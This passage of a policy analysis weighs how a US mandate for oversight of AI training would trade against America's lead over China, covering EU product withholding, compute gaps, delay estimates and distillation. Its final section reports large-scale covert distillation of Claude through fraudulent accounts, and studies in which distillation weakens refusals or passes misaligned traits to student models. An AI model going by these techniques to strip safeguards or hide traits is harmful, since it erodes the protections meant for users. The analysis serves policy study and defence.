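Apple's dispute with the EU is the longest-running case of a large company withholding AI products from a strict market. In June 2024 Apple said it would hold back three new features: Apple Intelligence, its set of AI tools; iPhone Mirroring, for using an iPhone from a Mac; and a form of screen sharing. According to Cult of Mac, Apple blamed "regulatory uncertainties brought about by the Digital Markets Act".

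The Digital Markets Act is a competition law that applies to "gatekeepers", the companies that run the largest digital platforms. According to the European Commission, a gatekeeper must give other companies access to the same operating system features that its own products use. Apple feared that if it released the features it had withheld from the EU, it would have to open them to competitors before it knew what the Commission would accept. Margrethe Vestager, then the EU's competition commissioner, replied that Apple had in effect admitted that the features would shut out competition.

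Apple Intelligence reached American iPhones in October 2024 and European ones in April 2025, after months of negotiations, according to The Next Web's *For the second time, Apple Intelligence is delayed in Europe*. The delay of about six months ended without the EU repealing the Digital Markets Act. Apple withheld iPhone Mirroring for longer, confirming in June 2025, a year after the first announcement, that the feature would stay out of the EU in that year's software too, according to AppleInsider. Live Translation, which interprets speech through Apple's earphones, missed its European launch in September 2025 and arrived in December. In the meantime, Apple had complained that the law was "forcing us to make some concerning changes", according to iDrop News' *Apple Confirms EU Digital Markets Act Is Blocking New iPhone Features*.

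The dispute grew in June 2026, when Apple introduced a rebuilt assistant called Siri AI and said it would not reach iPhones or iPads in the EU with that year's software. Apple argues in *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27* (2026) that the Commission's reading of the law would give any rival assistant nearly unlimited access to a user's device, so a hijacked assistant could read messages, make purchases or steal passwords. Apple had proposed an intermediary, the Trusted System Agent, through which rival assistants could safely use the same features as Siri AI. It wanted to launch its own assistant immediately and introduce the intermediary over 18 months.

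The Commission described the same proposal as a request for an 18-month exemption. ABC News' *Apple and Brussels blame each other for delaying European Union rollout* (2026) quotes its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, as saying that "absolutely nothing in the DMA prohibits Apple from introducing new products". He said an exemption would deny other AI assistants an equal chance with iPhone users, and likened it to a police officer excusing a driver from the speed limit. Il Sole 24 Ore also quotes him as saying that Apple had "simply been unable to develop interoperability solutions" that met EU standards. Lefebvre's *Siri AI en Europe* (2026) reports that the Commission published a question-and-answer page in August that also disputed Apple's version.

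Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, and the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, held talks on 30 June (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU tech chief and Tim Cook hold ‘constructive’ talks*), but the talks didn't end the dispute. By October, Siri AI was not expected on European iPhones before spring 2027, and Bloomberg reported that Apple had deliberately used its absence to put pressure on Brussels (Aymeric, 2026, *Siri AI*). The same month, Apple said its new home hub, HomeView, would not go on sale in the EU because it depends on Siri AI, according to a news item alongside MacRumors' *iOS 27 Features You Can't Use in the EU* (2026).

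Siri AI is available in the EU on Macs and the Vision Pro headset because those platforms don't carry the same gatekeeper duties as iPhones, according to 9to5Mac's *The new Siri won’t be available on iPhones in the EU* (2026). The Digital Markets Act is almost certainly why Apple withheld the assistant from iPhones, since the AI Act and European privacy law apply to Macs as well and so can't explain the difference.

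The comparison can't show whether Apple was unable to comply safely, was bargaining for a better rule, or both. The delay has given Apple some political leverage by turning the law "from a Brussels bubble debate into a consumer issue" (Markeviciute, 2026). If withholding a product can win a softer rule, a company may do it even when complying would cost less than the lost sales. The break-even calculation at the start of this section would then understate how often companies withdraw.

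### Meta's models, assistant and code of practice

Meta's disputes relate more directly to training, because the main one was about training data. In 2024 the company planned to train its models on public posts by European users of Facebook and Instagram. Ireland's Data Protection Commission, which supervises Meta's use of personal data in the EU, asked it to wait. In June Meta paused both the training and the European launch of its assistant, Meta AI, saying that without local data it could offer only a second-rate product. The Irish regulator, rather than the European Commission, was in charge, and it welcomed the pause.

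Meta launched Meta AI in the EU in March 2025, about nine months after the pause, as a text-only assistant. It had not trained the underlying model on its European users' data. In May 2025 the company began training on their public posts, with changes that the Irish regulator had requested. Data protection law delayed the product and changed the data used to train it, but Meta ended up with most of what it had wanted.

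In July 2024 Meta also told Axios that it would withhold its next multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, from the EU because of "the unpredictable nature of the European regulatory environment". Axios reported that the problem was data protection law, not the AI Act, which EU governments had recently approved. Meta still planned to release the models in Britain, where the data protection law was nearly identical, because it found the regulator there more predictable. This is good evidence that a company may withhold a product because it is unsure how officials will apply a rule, even if it can accept the rule itself.

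Meta's licence for Llama 3.2, an open-weight family released in September 2024, gave people living in the EU and companies based there no rights to the multimodal versions, though they could use products that others built with them. Meta kept this exclusion for Llama 4 in April 2025. Every model in that family was multimodal, so EU developers had no right to build on any of them. The exclusion had no fixed end date.

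In July 2025 Meta refused to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, PPC Land reported. Developers can sign the code voluntarily to show that they comply with the AI Act, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all did. Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, said that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. The Commission replied that companies that didn't sign would have to prove their compliance in other ways and might face closer scrutiny. Meta withdrew no products when it refused, though people often list the refusal among Europe's lost products. Meta AI stayed available in the EU, and the Act still applied to Meta.

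### What a clean test would look like

None of these cases involved a mandate for oversight of AI training. The Digital Markets Act governs rivals' access to a phone, data protection law governed which posts Meta could train on, and signing the code was optional. The withdrawals also don't show that any company moved its training elsewhere.

The cases are also a poor guide to how often companies withdraw. Markeviciute writes that a growing number of technology companies delay or withhold features in the EU, but judging how common this is would also require counting the products that arrived on time. The evidence does support the narrower conclusion that large companies will keep AI products out of a rich market for months, sometimes longer, when they find its rules too uncertain or hope to change them.

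A clean test would need a law that imposes a measurable cost on training and applies to models above a set size, wherever developers train them. Researchers would record when each model launched in the regulated market and in comparable markets. Suppose that after the law takes effect, the lag between US and EU launches rises from 20 days to 80 for large models, and from 20 days to 35 for smaller models that the law doesn't cover. The mandate would then account for about 45 of the 60 extra days for large models, provided nothing else had affected only those models. If the law required a one-month review, the review would account for 30 of those 45 days and the developers' own decisions for about 15.

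Researchers would have to count separately the models that never reached the European Union, since an average lag leaves them out. They would also need to know whether developers sold the version subject to oversight elsewhere, which would be evidence of a Brussels effect. Developers might keep some models just below the size threshold to avoid the law, so an unusual cluster of models there would be a sign that the comparison was unreliable.

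Withholding a model as a bargaining tactic is harder to distinguish from withholding it because of cost. A developer deterred by compliance costs can be expected to withhold the model until those costs fall or the market grows. If a developer releases its model soon after legislators reject its proposed amendments, and neither the rule nor the cost of compliance has changed, it was probably bargaining.

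## How large the American lead is and how much oversight it could pay for

An American rule on AI sales can bind Chinese developers when they sell in the United States, but not when they train models in their own laboratories. If the United States required its own developers to undergo oversight during training, it would therefore lose some of its lead, meaning the time a follower needs to reach the leader's present level. Most recent estimates put American models about four to nine months ahead of Chinese ones. The hypothetical mandate, which would increase training compute by 30 per cent and add a one-month review, would use up about two or three of those months.

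### Estimates in months

Test scores alone don't show how many months one country is behind another. The Next Web's *Stanford's AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) reports that the best American model was only 2.7 per cent ahead of the best Chinese one, although American private investment in AI was 23 times China's. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), the source of the 2.7 per cent figure, concludes that the gap has almost completely closed. But closing a 2.7 per cent gap could take two weeks or a year, depending on how hard the remaining questions are.

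In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, an American government body, reported that the best American model it tested solved over 20 per cent more software engineering and cybersecurity tasks than DeepSeek's best. That is a clear lead, but it doesn't convert directly into months or years either.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts many tests on one scale. It gives each model a capability number and each test a difficulty number, chosen to best fit 1,324 scores from 179 models. The best models improved by about 0.55 units a year on this scale, so a gap of 0.2 units equals a little over four months of progress. Epoch AI, the research group where three of the five authors work, keeps an updated version of the scale called the Epoch Capabilities Index.

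| Source | Estimated gap | What it compares |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 | Chinese and American models, 2023 to December 2025 |
| Epoch AI | 4 months on average | Open-weight and closed models since January 2026 |
| Dario Amodei, November 2026 | Rarely more than 6 to 12 months | Chinese and American models |
| Michael Parekh, November 2026 | 9 months, up from 3 to 6 | Chinese and American models |

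The seven-month average is the best direct measurement, but it is a year old. The four-month figure is newer but compares types of model rather than countries. The best open-weight models are now Chinese, so the best Chinese model must be at least as good as the best open one. That would put the gap between the countries at four months or less on this index.

The two estimates based on personal judgement are longer. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the essay in which Amodei gives his. Parekh, a technology commentator, expects the lead to grow because Washington and American laboratories moved in November to restrict China's access to chips and model outputs. *AI: China's Growing US Tech Eclipse* (Parekh, 2026) offers nine months as an illustration of that trend, which no test can confirm yet.

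Benchmarks may also make trailing models look better than they are, because developers can tune a model to well-known tests. Kimi K3, released in July 2026, shows how much the choice of test matters. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that on 35 benchmarks published by K3's maker, Moonshot, K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 but Claude Fable 5 on only 12. An independent index ranked it third, behind Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol. Fable 5 had come out only the month before, so K3 was close to the frontier, but it was still behind on the tests Moonshot chose.

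### The gap in compute

The United States leads by much more in compute. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, estimated that one of China's largest AI data centres, in Inner Mongolia, had computing power equal to about 81,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, with a 90 per cent range of 36,000 to 141,000. They counted cooling units in satellite images, worked out how much heat the units could remove, and from that estimated how much power the computers could draw. They then used Huawei's chip sales to estimate which chips were inside.

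The world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, has about 14 times as much computing power as Huawei's Horinger data centre. Horinger is also growing slowly. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that it will have the equivalent of 141,000 H100s in early 2028.

Comparing two sites can't establish the gap between two countries, but Huawei's total sales also suggest an American lead. By the end of March 2026, Huawei had sold about 907,000 of its Ascend 910C chips, each with roughly three-quarters of the computing power of an H100. Together they equal about 690,000 H100s, well below the roughly 1.1 million at Colossus 2 alone. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimates that Huawei will produce about one twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia. The gap in computing power available to each country's developers is smaller, because Chinese developers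 also use Nvidia chips, some of them rented abroad.

The American lead looks much smaller when measured by data-centre power capacity. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) puts this at 56 gigawatts in the United States and over 24 in China, little more than two to one. But these totals include ordinary data centres, and Huawei's chips do less computation with each unit of electricity.

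### Why a compute lead is worth fewer months than it seems

Ho and colleagues estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls about sixfold each year as algorithms improve. At that rate, a developer with one-fourteenth of the leader's compute would need about 18 months to match the leader's current model, or about 10 months if its compute also grew fourfold a year. Most measured leads are shorter, so something other than compute must be helping Chinese developers.

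Part of the explanation is that a frontier model doesn't need the largest data centre. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), by Anthropic's chief science officer, contains the company's measurements. Kaplan wrote that better algorithms have driven most of the recent growth in capability, as the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reports in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10²⁶ calculations in training.

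Horinger could manage a run of that size. Its chips can perform at most about 1.6 × 10²⁰ operations a second. At 30 per cent of that rate, 10²⁶ operations would take about 24 days, or roughly seven weeks with the more precise arithmetic that some training uses. China therefore has enough compute for a frontier training run if its developers have algorithms as good as Anthropic's. Algorithms also spread more easily than chips, partly through the copying of American models.

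Post-training makes compute a less reliable measure of capability. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had the same pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning begins, yet their scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index rose from 130 to 140.5. A developer can evidently make large gains without a better pretrained model.

Kaplan calls compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because developers need it to test ideas, generate artificial training data and run reinforcement learning. Some algorithms also bring large gains only at large scale, as Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*. In a hypothetical example, the same technique makes a small training run 1.1 times as efficient and a large one 4 times as efficient. A Chinese developer that copies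 an American method but runs it on less compute may therefore gain less from the method.

### Models that nobody outside has tested

Public estimates of the American lead compare released models, but the leading American developers use better ones internally. Kaplan's charts include an unreleased Anthropic model from November 2026 that scores 186.3 on the company's index, compared with 179.4 for Fable 5.2, its best released model. Anthropic's unreleased models gained 10.5 points between August and November, so the 6.9-point gap is about two months of progress at that pace.

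The American lead could therefore be about two months longer than public tests suggest. But Chinese developers may hold back models too, and nobody has published comparable figures for them. The uncertainty from unreleased models is about as large as the delay the hypothetical mandate would cause.

### What the mandate costs in months

Suppose a developer's compute is fixed and the mandate makes it use 1.3 times as much for the same result. The developer then has to wait until better algorithms reduce the requirement by the same factor. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, the wait is:

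months lost = 12 × ln(1.3) ÷ ln(6) ≈ 1.8

The one-month review brings the total delay to 2.8 months. A developer that can buy the extra compute would spend money instead and lose only the month of review.

In practice, training compute also grows. For the most notable models, it has grown 4.1-fold a year since 2010, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025). Combined with sixfold annual gains in efficiency, this means effective compute grows about 25-fold a year, so a developer catches up sooner. The figures below use both assumptions.

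| Compute needed | Months lost, fixed compute | With review | Months lost, growing compute | With review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times as much | 1.8 | 2.8 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| 2 times as much | 4.6 | 5.6 | 2.6 | 3.6 |
| 10 times as much | 15.4 | 16.4 | 8.6 | 9.6 |

A more recent measure of growth barely changes the result. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. At that rate, the 30 per cent requirement would cause a delay of 1.1 months instead of 1.0.

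The figures for growing compute fit a lead estimated from past progress better, because that progress came from both improved algorithms and more compute. By those figures, the hypothetical mandate would use up half of a four-month lead and less than a third of a seven-month one. A mandate that doubled the compute needed would use up nearly all of a four-month lead. One that raised it tenfold would erase the lead unless the lead were close to the longest that Epoch AI has recorded.

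The sixfold rate is very uncertain. Ho and colleagues estimated it from three families of Meta's Llama models, with central estimates of 4, 5 and 20, and their full range runs from no improvement to 50-fold. With fixed compute, a fourfold rate would lengthen the delay from the 30 per cent requirement to 2.3 months, and a 20-fold rate would shorten it to 1.1 months.

Progress may also have sped up since they made their estimate. If its speed doubled, the same gap in capability would represent half as many months, so a seven-month lead would shrink to three and a half. The delay from the extra compute would also halve, but the review would still last a month. The mandate would then use up 1.5 months, or 43 per cent of the lead instead of 29. A fixed waiting period therefore takes up a larger share of the lead as AI development accelerates.

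### When the cost compounds

A requirement to use 30 per cent more compute for every model delays each one by a month. The delay doesn't grow from one model to the next unless the mandate also slows the research that leads to later models.

Suppose oversight takes enough staff and computing time away from research that efficiency improves fivefold a year instead of sixfold. If compute also keeps growing, the developer loses another 0.7 months each year. After three years, the delay from the mandate has grown from two months to about four.

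AI systems now do part of this research, so delays can also compound by slowing work on later models. If the review kept each new model out of the developer's own research as well as off the market, a developer that made three models a year could lose up to three months a year. Anthropic has accepted a milder delay of this kind and will wait 14 days before using a new model to improve future ones, according to Gangwar (2026), in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*. Its researchers can keep using the previous model in the meantime, so they should lose much less than 14 days of progress.

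How much less depends on how far AI speeds up research. METR, an outside evaluation group, tried to assess this in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that it could help competitors. Researchers at both organisations remained very uncertain how to interpret the evidence they had seen, and a legislature would have even less of it.

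### Spending a lead on safety

A government with a lead can let its developers slow down to make their models safer, as long as they speed up again before rivals overtake them. In September 2026 Amodei argued for slowing the growth of capabilities so that work on preventing harm can keep up. Two months later he announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. He called the delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is about half of the 2.8 months that the hypothetical mandate would set developers back with fixed compute.

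*Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025), by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, bases its four plans on how much time is available. With a strong international agreement, developers might have about ten years. Without one, they might have one to three years if the American government made misalignment risk a top priority. A leading company acting without much government help might have a lead of two to nine months and spend most of it on the problem. In the least favourable plan, the company isn't willing to spend much of its lead, and at most a few dozen concerned employees do what they can to reduce the risk.

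The hypothetical mandate would fit within the third plan unless the lead were near the bottom of that range. A tenfold compute requirement would need either a treaty or government action on the scale of the second plan.

Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose a way to slow down without leaving chips idle. In their example, a company cuts the share of its compute that goes to improving capabilities from 66 to 20 per cent and uses just over half of its total to serve customers. If the only effect were to shrink each training run by the same proportion, and compute kept growing, the delay would be about 4.5 months. The actual delay would be longer, because the cut would also slow research. Only a country with a fairly long lead could do this alone.

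Using a lead for oversight helps only if the time goes to work that reduces the risk, and a month-long review that examines nothing does not. The lead must also last long enough to use, which is less likely if training takes little computation, as backslashN (2026) points out in *backslashN's Shortform*. One plan for international monitoring assumed that governments could safely publish new algorithms because inspectors would watch every cluster of chips large enough to use them. If a frontier model needs fewer than 10²⁶ calculations, many more clusters are large enough. Another commenter replied that Anthropic's description covered only most of its 2026 models, so the largest ones may have used more than that.

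The same figures affect which models a mandate would cover. A mandate that copied the 10²⁶ threshold in California's SB 53 would miss many frontier models. Since June 2026, Anthropic has been asking for a threshold one-tenth as high.

### Reasons a lead might not be available to spend

A government may not know how long its lead is. Published estimates of China's data-centre capacity differ by a factor of 15, according to Everlyn and colleagues. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that Washington can't know how China uses its compute without better information about who is renting chips. If the United States believed it was nine months ahead and imposed a doubling of compute with a review, it would expect to keep a lead of more than five months, but it would keep less than two weeks if it was only four months ahead.

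Domestic competition is a more immediate obstacle to voluntary restraint than competition with China. The ten most capable models in Ho and colleagues' data, from several American companies, were within about 0.2 units of one another, or a little over four months. If a company is seven months ahead of China but only two months ahead of its nearest American rival, it can delay for only two months before the rival overtakes it, even though the country as a whole could delay for seven.

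Some of those rivals have welcomed the idea of slowing down. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) notes that Sam Altman and Elon Musk both responded favourably to Amodei's September essay. But Karpf thinks a handful of companies racing for customers and investors shouldn't regulate themselves. This is a strong argument for a binding mandate, because a law that slows every American frontier developer by the same amount doesn't change their ranking and lets the country use its whole lead over China for oversight.

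A mandate can't guarantee that the government will want to use the lead for oversight. An administration that regards AI as a military contest may prefer to preserve the whole lead, or use the most capable models for weapons and cyber operations. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that democracies need enough AI capability to defend themselves, but asks how a small advantage in models becomes military dominance and how China would react to an overwhelming one. If China responded by speeding up its own programme, there would be less time for safety. An oversight duty already in law would make it harder for a government to divert the lead to military ends, though a legislature could repeal it.

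### Measurements that would settle what is affordable

The most useful measurement would test the best unreleased models in both countries under the same conditions. Even Kaplan's comparison with OpenAI does not meet this standard, because Anthropic tested its own models with its best internal settings and OpenAI's with public ones. An American regulator could test every domestic developer's unreleased models under the same conditions. For Chinese models, it would have to rely on released versions and intelligence unless the Chinese government agreed to take part.

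Regulators would also need to know how much extra compute oversight requires at full scale. A developer could train two versions of a mid-sized model on the same data, one with the required oversight and one without, and measure how much extra compute the first needs to match the second. Repeating the test at several sizes would show whether this overhead grows or shrinks as models get larger. These models would also give a much better estimate of yearly efficiency gains than three old families of Llama models.

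Records of how developers divide their compute would show whether a mandate takes compute from research, from customers or from chips that would otherwise stand idle. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives a first public snapshot of this division. It also measures how much of the company's research is done by AI and how well the company oversees its AI agents. Dean and Larsen think a company under pressure could cheat on basic compute reports, but that stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6 per cent.

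Publishing all this would help rivals. When OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, released the company's pretraining results in November 2026, he acknowledged that the figures give competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand" (quoted in Mowshowitz 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). A regulator could collect the details in confidence and publish only its estimates of the lead and of the delay, in months, that the mandate causes. It would have to update both often, because *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues 2026) reports that the abilities most relevant to AI research are improving quickly and becoming harder to measure.

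## Copying of frontier models by foreign developers

A foreign developer can narrow the American lead without matching American research if it can learn from finished American models. The usual method is distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. If distillation works well, a country that requires training oversight bears the burden of it, while rivals get much of the resulting capability without that burden. But rivals who depend on copying also have less to copy when the leader slows down.

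### How distillation works

Suppose a Chinese developer wants its model to fix software bugs as well as an American one does. It could proceed like this:

1. It sends the American model 100,000 faulty programs and asks for corrections.
2. It receives a corrected version of each, often with an account of how the model found the fault.
3. It runs the corrected programs and discards those that still fail.
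4. It trains its own model to give the remaining answers when it sees the same faulty programs.

At 10,000 tokens per exchange and $10 per million tokens, 100,000 answers from an American model cost a copier $10,000. The American developer paid far more for the experts, failed experiments and computing power for reinforcement learning that it took to train a model to solve such tasks. The copier skips most of that work but still needs a good pretrained model to start from.

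Computer scientists first used "distillation" more narrowly, to mean training a student model to match the probabilities that a teacher model gives to each possible next word. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert points out in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that American companies don't show customers the information this requires. Copying a model through a commercial service is therefore a way of producing artificial training data, which developers everywhere do. Frontier developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. The current dispute is about companies covertly distilling a competitor's model against its terms of service.

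### The 2026 disclosures

The most detailed accusations come from Anthropic. In February, its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct over 16 million exchanges with Claude. In September, its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) named seven Chinese developers and gave much larger numbers. All the figures below are minimums.

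| Developer | Exchanges reported in February | Exchanges reported in September | Main targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | None | 151 million, May to July | Reasoning, software engineering, long tasks |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million, May to July | Reasoning, tool use, coding, data analysis, computer use, vision |
| MiniMax | 13 million | No count | Coding and tool use by AI agents |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million in 14 days of July | Reasoning, grading of answers, politically sensitive questions |
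| Zhipu | None | 3.4 million in 17 days of June and July | Reasoning, cybersecurity |
| Xiaomi | None | 400,000 in 20 days of March and April | Coding, better training data |

The seventh developer, SenseTime, bought recorded conversations with Claude from third parties. In the February account, DeepSeek asked Claude for replies about dissidents and party leaders that Chinese censors would accept. According to the September report, DeepSeek and Moonshot also passed some of their customers' requests to Claude without telling the customers, and kept exchanges for training.

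These counts come from one company and cover periods of different lengths. The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), an American think tank, warns in *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* (2026) that nobody has independently verified such figures. They also can't simply be added up, because the 28.8 million exchanges that Anthropic attributed to Alibaba in June cover a period that overlaps with the September figure.

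In February, OpenAI told the House Select Committee on China that DeepSeek employees had "developed code to access U.S. AI models and obtain outputs for distillation", as quoted in Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* (2026). On 30 September, OpenAI accused Moonshot of copying its models on a large scale (Ruberry, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*, 2026).

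Three American security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, supported the accusations in an advisory of 8 September, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They named six companies and called distillation the "critical core" of their model development. The agencies wrote that DeepSeek copied GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 between late 2024 and mid-2025, but OpenAI and Anthropic didn't release those models until August and September 2025.

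China's Ministry of Commerce called the American claims "groundless and legally unsound", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026). The denial by Alibaba that SCSP mentions concerns a separate allegation about the supply of chips.

### How much the copying contributed

None of the disclosures measures how much copying improved the developers' models. Lambert wrote in February that he wouldn't call copying a crucial factor in the Chinese developers' post-training. He considered DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges negligible. He estimated 150 to 400 billion tokens for Moonshot and MiniMax together. That is substantial compared with the 20 billion in the fine-tuning dataset for Olmo 3, an open model he worked on.

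He doubted that so much data would easily make a model more capable. Answers from a stronger model sometimes worsen the model trained on them, for reasons researchers struggle to predict. Large-scale reinforcement learning also requires a model to learn from its own attempts. Generating those attempts takes most of the compute, and another model's answers can't replace them.

Lambert was judging much smaller numbers than Anthropic later reported. At the same number of tokens per exchange, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would total 1.5 to 3.8 trillion tokens, about ten times his estimate for the other two companies. His point about reinforcement learning still applies at that scale.

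*Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (Xu Chao, 2026) reports results that Anthropic published from training a model to copy Claude Opus 4.8. When trained on Claude's full reasoning, the model scored 80.4 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs. When trained on summaries of the reasoning instead, it scored 71.8 per cent, so access to the full reasoning added 8.6 points. Without the model's score before training, these results don't show how much it gained from Claude overall.

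The gap between American and Chinese models is also inconclusive. By SCSP's reading of the Epoch index, it shrank from about 26 points in September 2023 to 3 in January 2025, then widened to 9 by November 2025. The American agencies say Chinese developers were copying while it widened too. They also say Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. But K3 came out only a month after Fable 5, so that data could have influenced only the last weeks of K3's training.

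Copying probably helps most with skills a developer doesn't yet know how to train, such as using software tools over many steps. Nobody has published a credible estimate of how many months copying saves.

### Whether safeguards pass to the copy

Anthropic wrote in February that illicit copies were unlikely to keep its safeguards, and in September that the safeguards do not transfer. The filters that screen conversations do not transfer, because they run separately from the model and nobody can copy them by collecting its answers. The claim is less certain for refusals, because developers train them into the model itself, and a copier could train its own model to refuse too.

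A developer that copies a frontier model by asking it only about programming will collect few refusals, and training on the answers may make its own model less likely to refuse harmful requests. *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) tested this by distilling a teacher model's performance on harmless tasks into student models that had already learned to refuse harmful requests. Across several model families, the students became more useful but also more likely to comply with harmful requests. The fine-tuning trained only a small number of added parameters, so the size of the effect might differ in full training.

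Other behaviour changes less predictably. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) compared models distilled from a reasoning model with ordinary instruction-following ones. On harmless prompts, toxic output rose only from 17.7 to 20.3 per cent, but agreement with stereotypes more than doubled, from 4.9 to 10.5 per cent. The distilled models protected private data much better. In one type of attack, the share of attempts that leaked data fell from 96.5 to 49.7 per cent.

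A developer that wants its copy to be safe has better options. *SafeSteer* (2026) modified a teacher so that it refused nearly everything, including almost all of 805 harmless instructions. The students picked up its safety features without refusing the harmless instructions. A poor teacher can make the student much less useful, though. In *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026), a student with 14 billion parameters lost 48 to 57 per cent of its general usefulness when it learned safety from the reasoning of a model about a tenth of its size.

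*Can Native Safety Travel?* (2026) cites two 2025 papers in which student models trained on an aligned teacher model's answers could end up less safe. It examines a different method, in which the student writes its own answers and the teacher supervises them. This method usually requires the teacher's probabilities, which a customer of an American company can't get. A Chinese developer could use a safe teacher of its own if it chose to.

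Traits can also pass from a teacher model to a student model without anyone intending it, an effect called subliminal learning. Alex Cloud and colleagues demonstrated this in 2025 with a teacher that had been given a preference for owls and then generated lists of numbers. A student trained on those numbers named owls as its favourite animal over 60 per cent of the time, up from 12 per cent. Misaligned behaviour spread in the same way. *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation* (2026) extends this work. It weakens a teacher's tendency to refuse by controlled amounts and measures how much of the change reaches the student.

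However, Cloud and colleagues found that the effect largely disappeared when teacher and student came from different base models. Chinese developers train their own base models, so their models probably wouldn't pick up Claude's hidden traits this way, whether good or bad.

The safety of a copy therefore depends mainly on what the developer copying it does. If an American mandate produced a model that was honest about its mistakes, a Chinese developer could copy the model's programming skill without copying its honesty. The mandate would still make American models safer, but it would do little to make the copies safer.

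American safeguards can affect which abilities a copier obtains. Anthropic reports that Zhipu tried to copy the cyber capabilities of Fable, found that the safeguards spoiled its results and gave up. Its employees then switched to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model because they judged the safeguards on those models to be weaker. Anthropic has an interest in this account, but a copier with several suppliers could be expected to act this way. Strict safeguards at one company do little to prevent copying if a competitor sells similar answers without them.

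### When slowing the leader slows the follower

A foreign developer can learn from a finished American model without paying for the extra compute that the hypothetical mandate requires. If the oversight improves the model's answers, as debate training did at DeepMind, the foreign developer may benefit from that too.

The opposite argument appeared in September 2026, in an analysis summarised in *AI regulation could boost US security and slow China, analysis says* (2026). The analysis compared the United States to a speedboat pulling China as a water skier, who slows down when the boat does. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, attributed Chinese reliance on distillation to a shortage of computing power. He put China's computing power at about a tenth of the American total.

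Whether the comparison holds depends on how fast the follower can advance without new models to copy. Suppose a Chinese developer is seven months behind and a mandate stops American progress for three months, slightly longer than the delay estimated for the hypothetical mandate. Each level in the table represents one month of normal American progress. A dependent follower can only copy, and matches each American model seven months after its release. An independent follower gains one level a month through its own research, regardless of American progress.

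| Month | American developers | Dependent follower | Independent follower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (delay starts) | 20 | 13 | 13 |
| 3 (delay ends) | 20 | 16 | 16 |
| 7 | 24 | 20 | 20 |
| 10 | 27 | 20 | 23 |
| 13 | 30 | 23 | 26 |

For the first seven months, the two followers make identical progress, because the dependent one is still catching up with models released before the delay. The American lead over both drops to four months. The dependent follower then runs out of new models to copy and stalls for three months, which restores the lead over it to seven months. The lead over the independent follower stays at four.

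Slowing the leading developer also slows a follower that depends on copying its models, but only after a lag as long as the original lead. In the meantime, critics could point to the shrinking lead, and no one could tell from test scores whether the loss was permanent. Even a temporary loss could matter if a crisis came during those months.

A longer delay widens the gap between followers that rely on copying American models and those that develop their own. A tenfold compute requirement plus the review would delay American developers by about 9.6 months. A dependent follower could then catch up with them but not overtake them, whereas an independent one would end up 2.6 months ahead.

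Real followers fall somewhere between these extremes. A rough formula for the lead that a country loses permanently is:

lead lost = delay × follower's speed without copying, as a share of its normal speed

If a Chinese developer could progress at 40 per cent of its normal speed with no new frontier models to copy, a three-month delay would shorten the United States' lead by 1.2 months.

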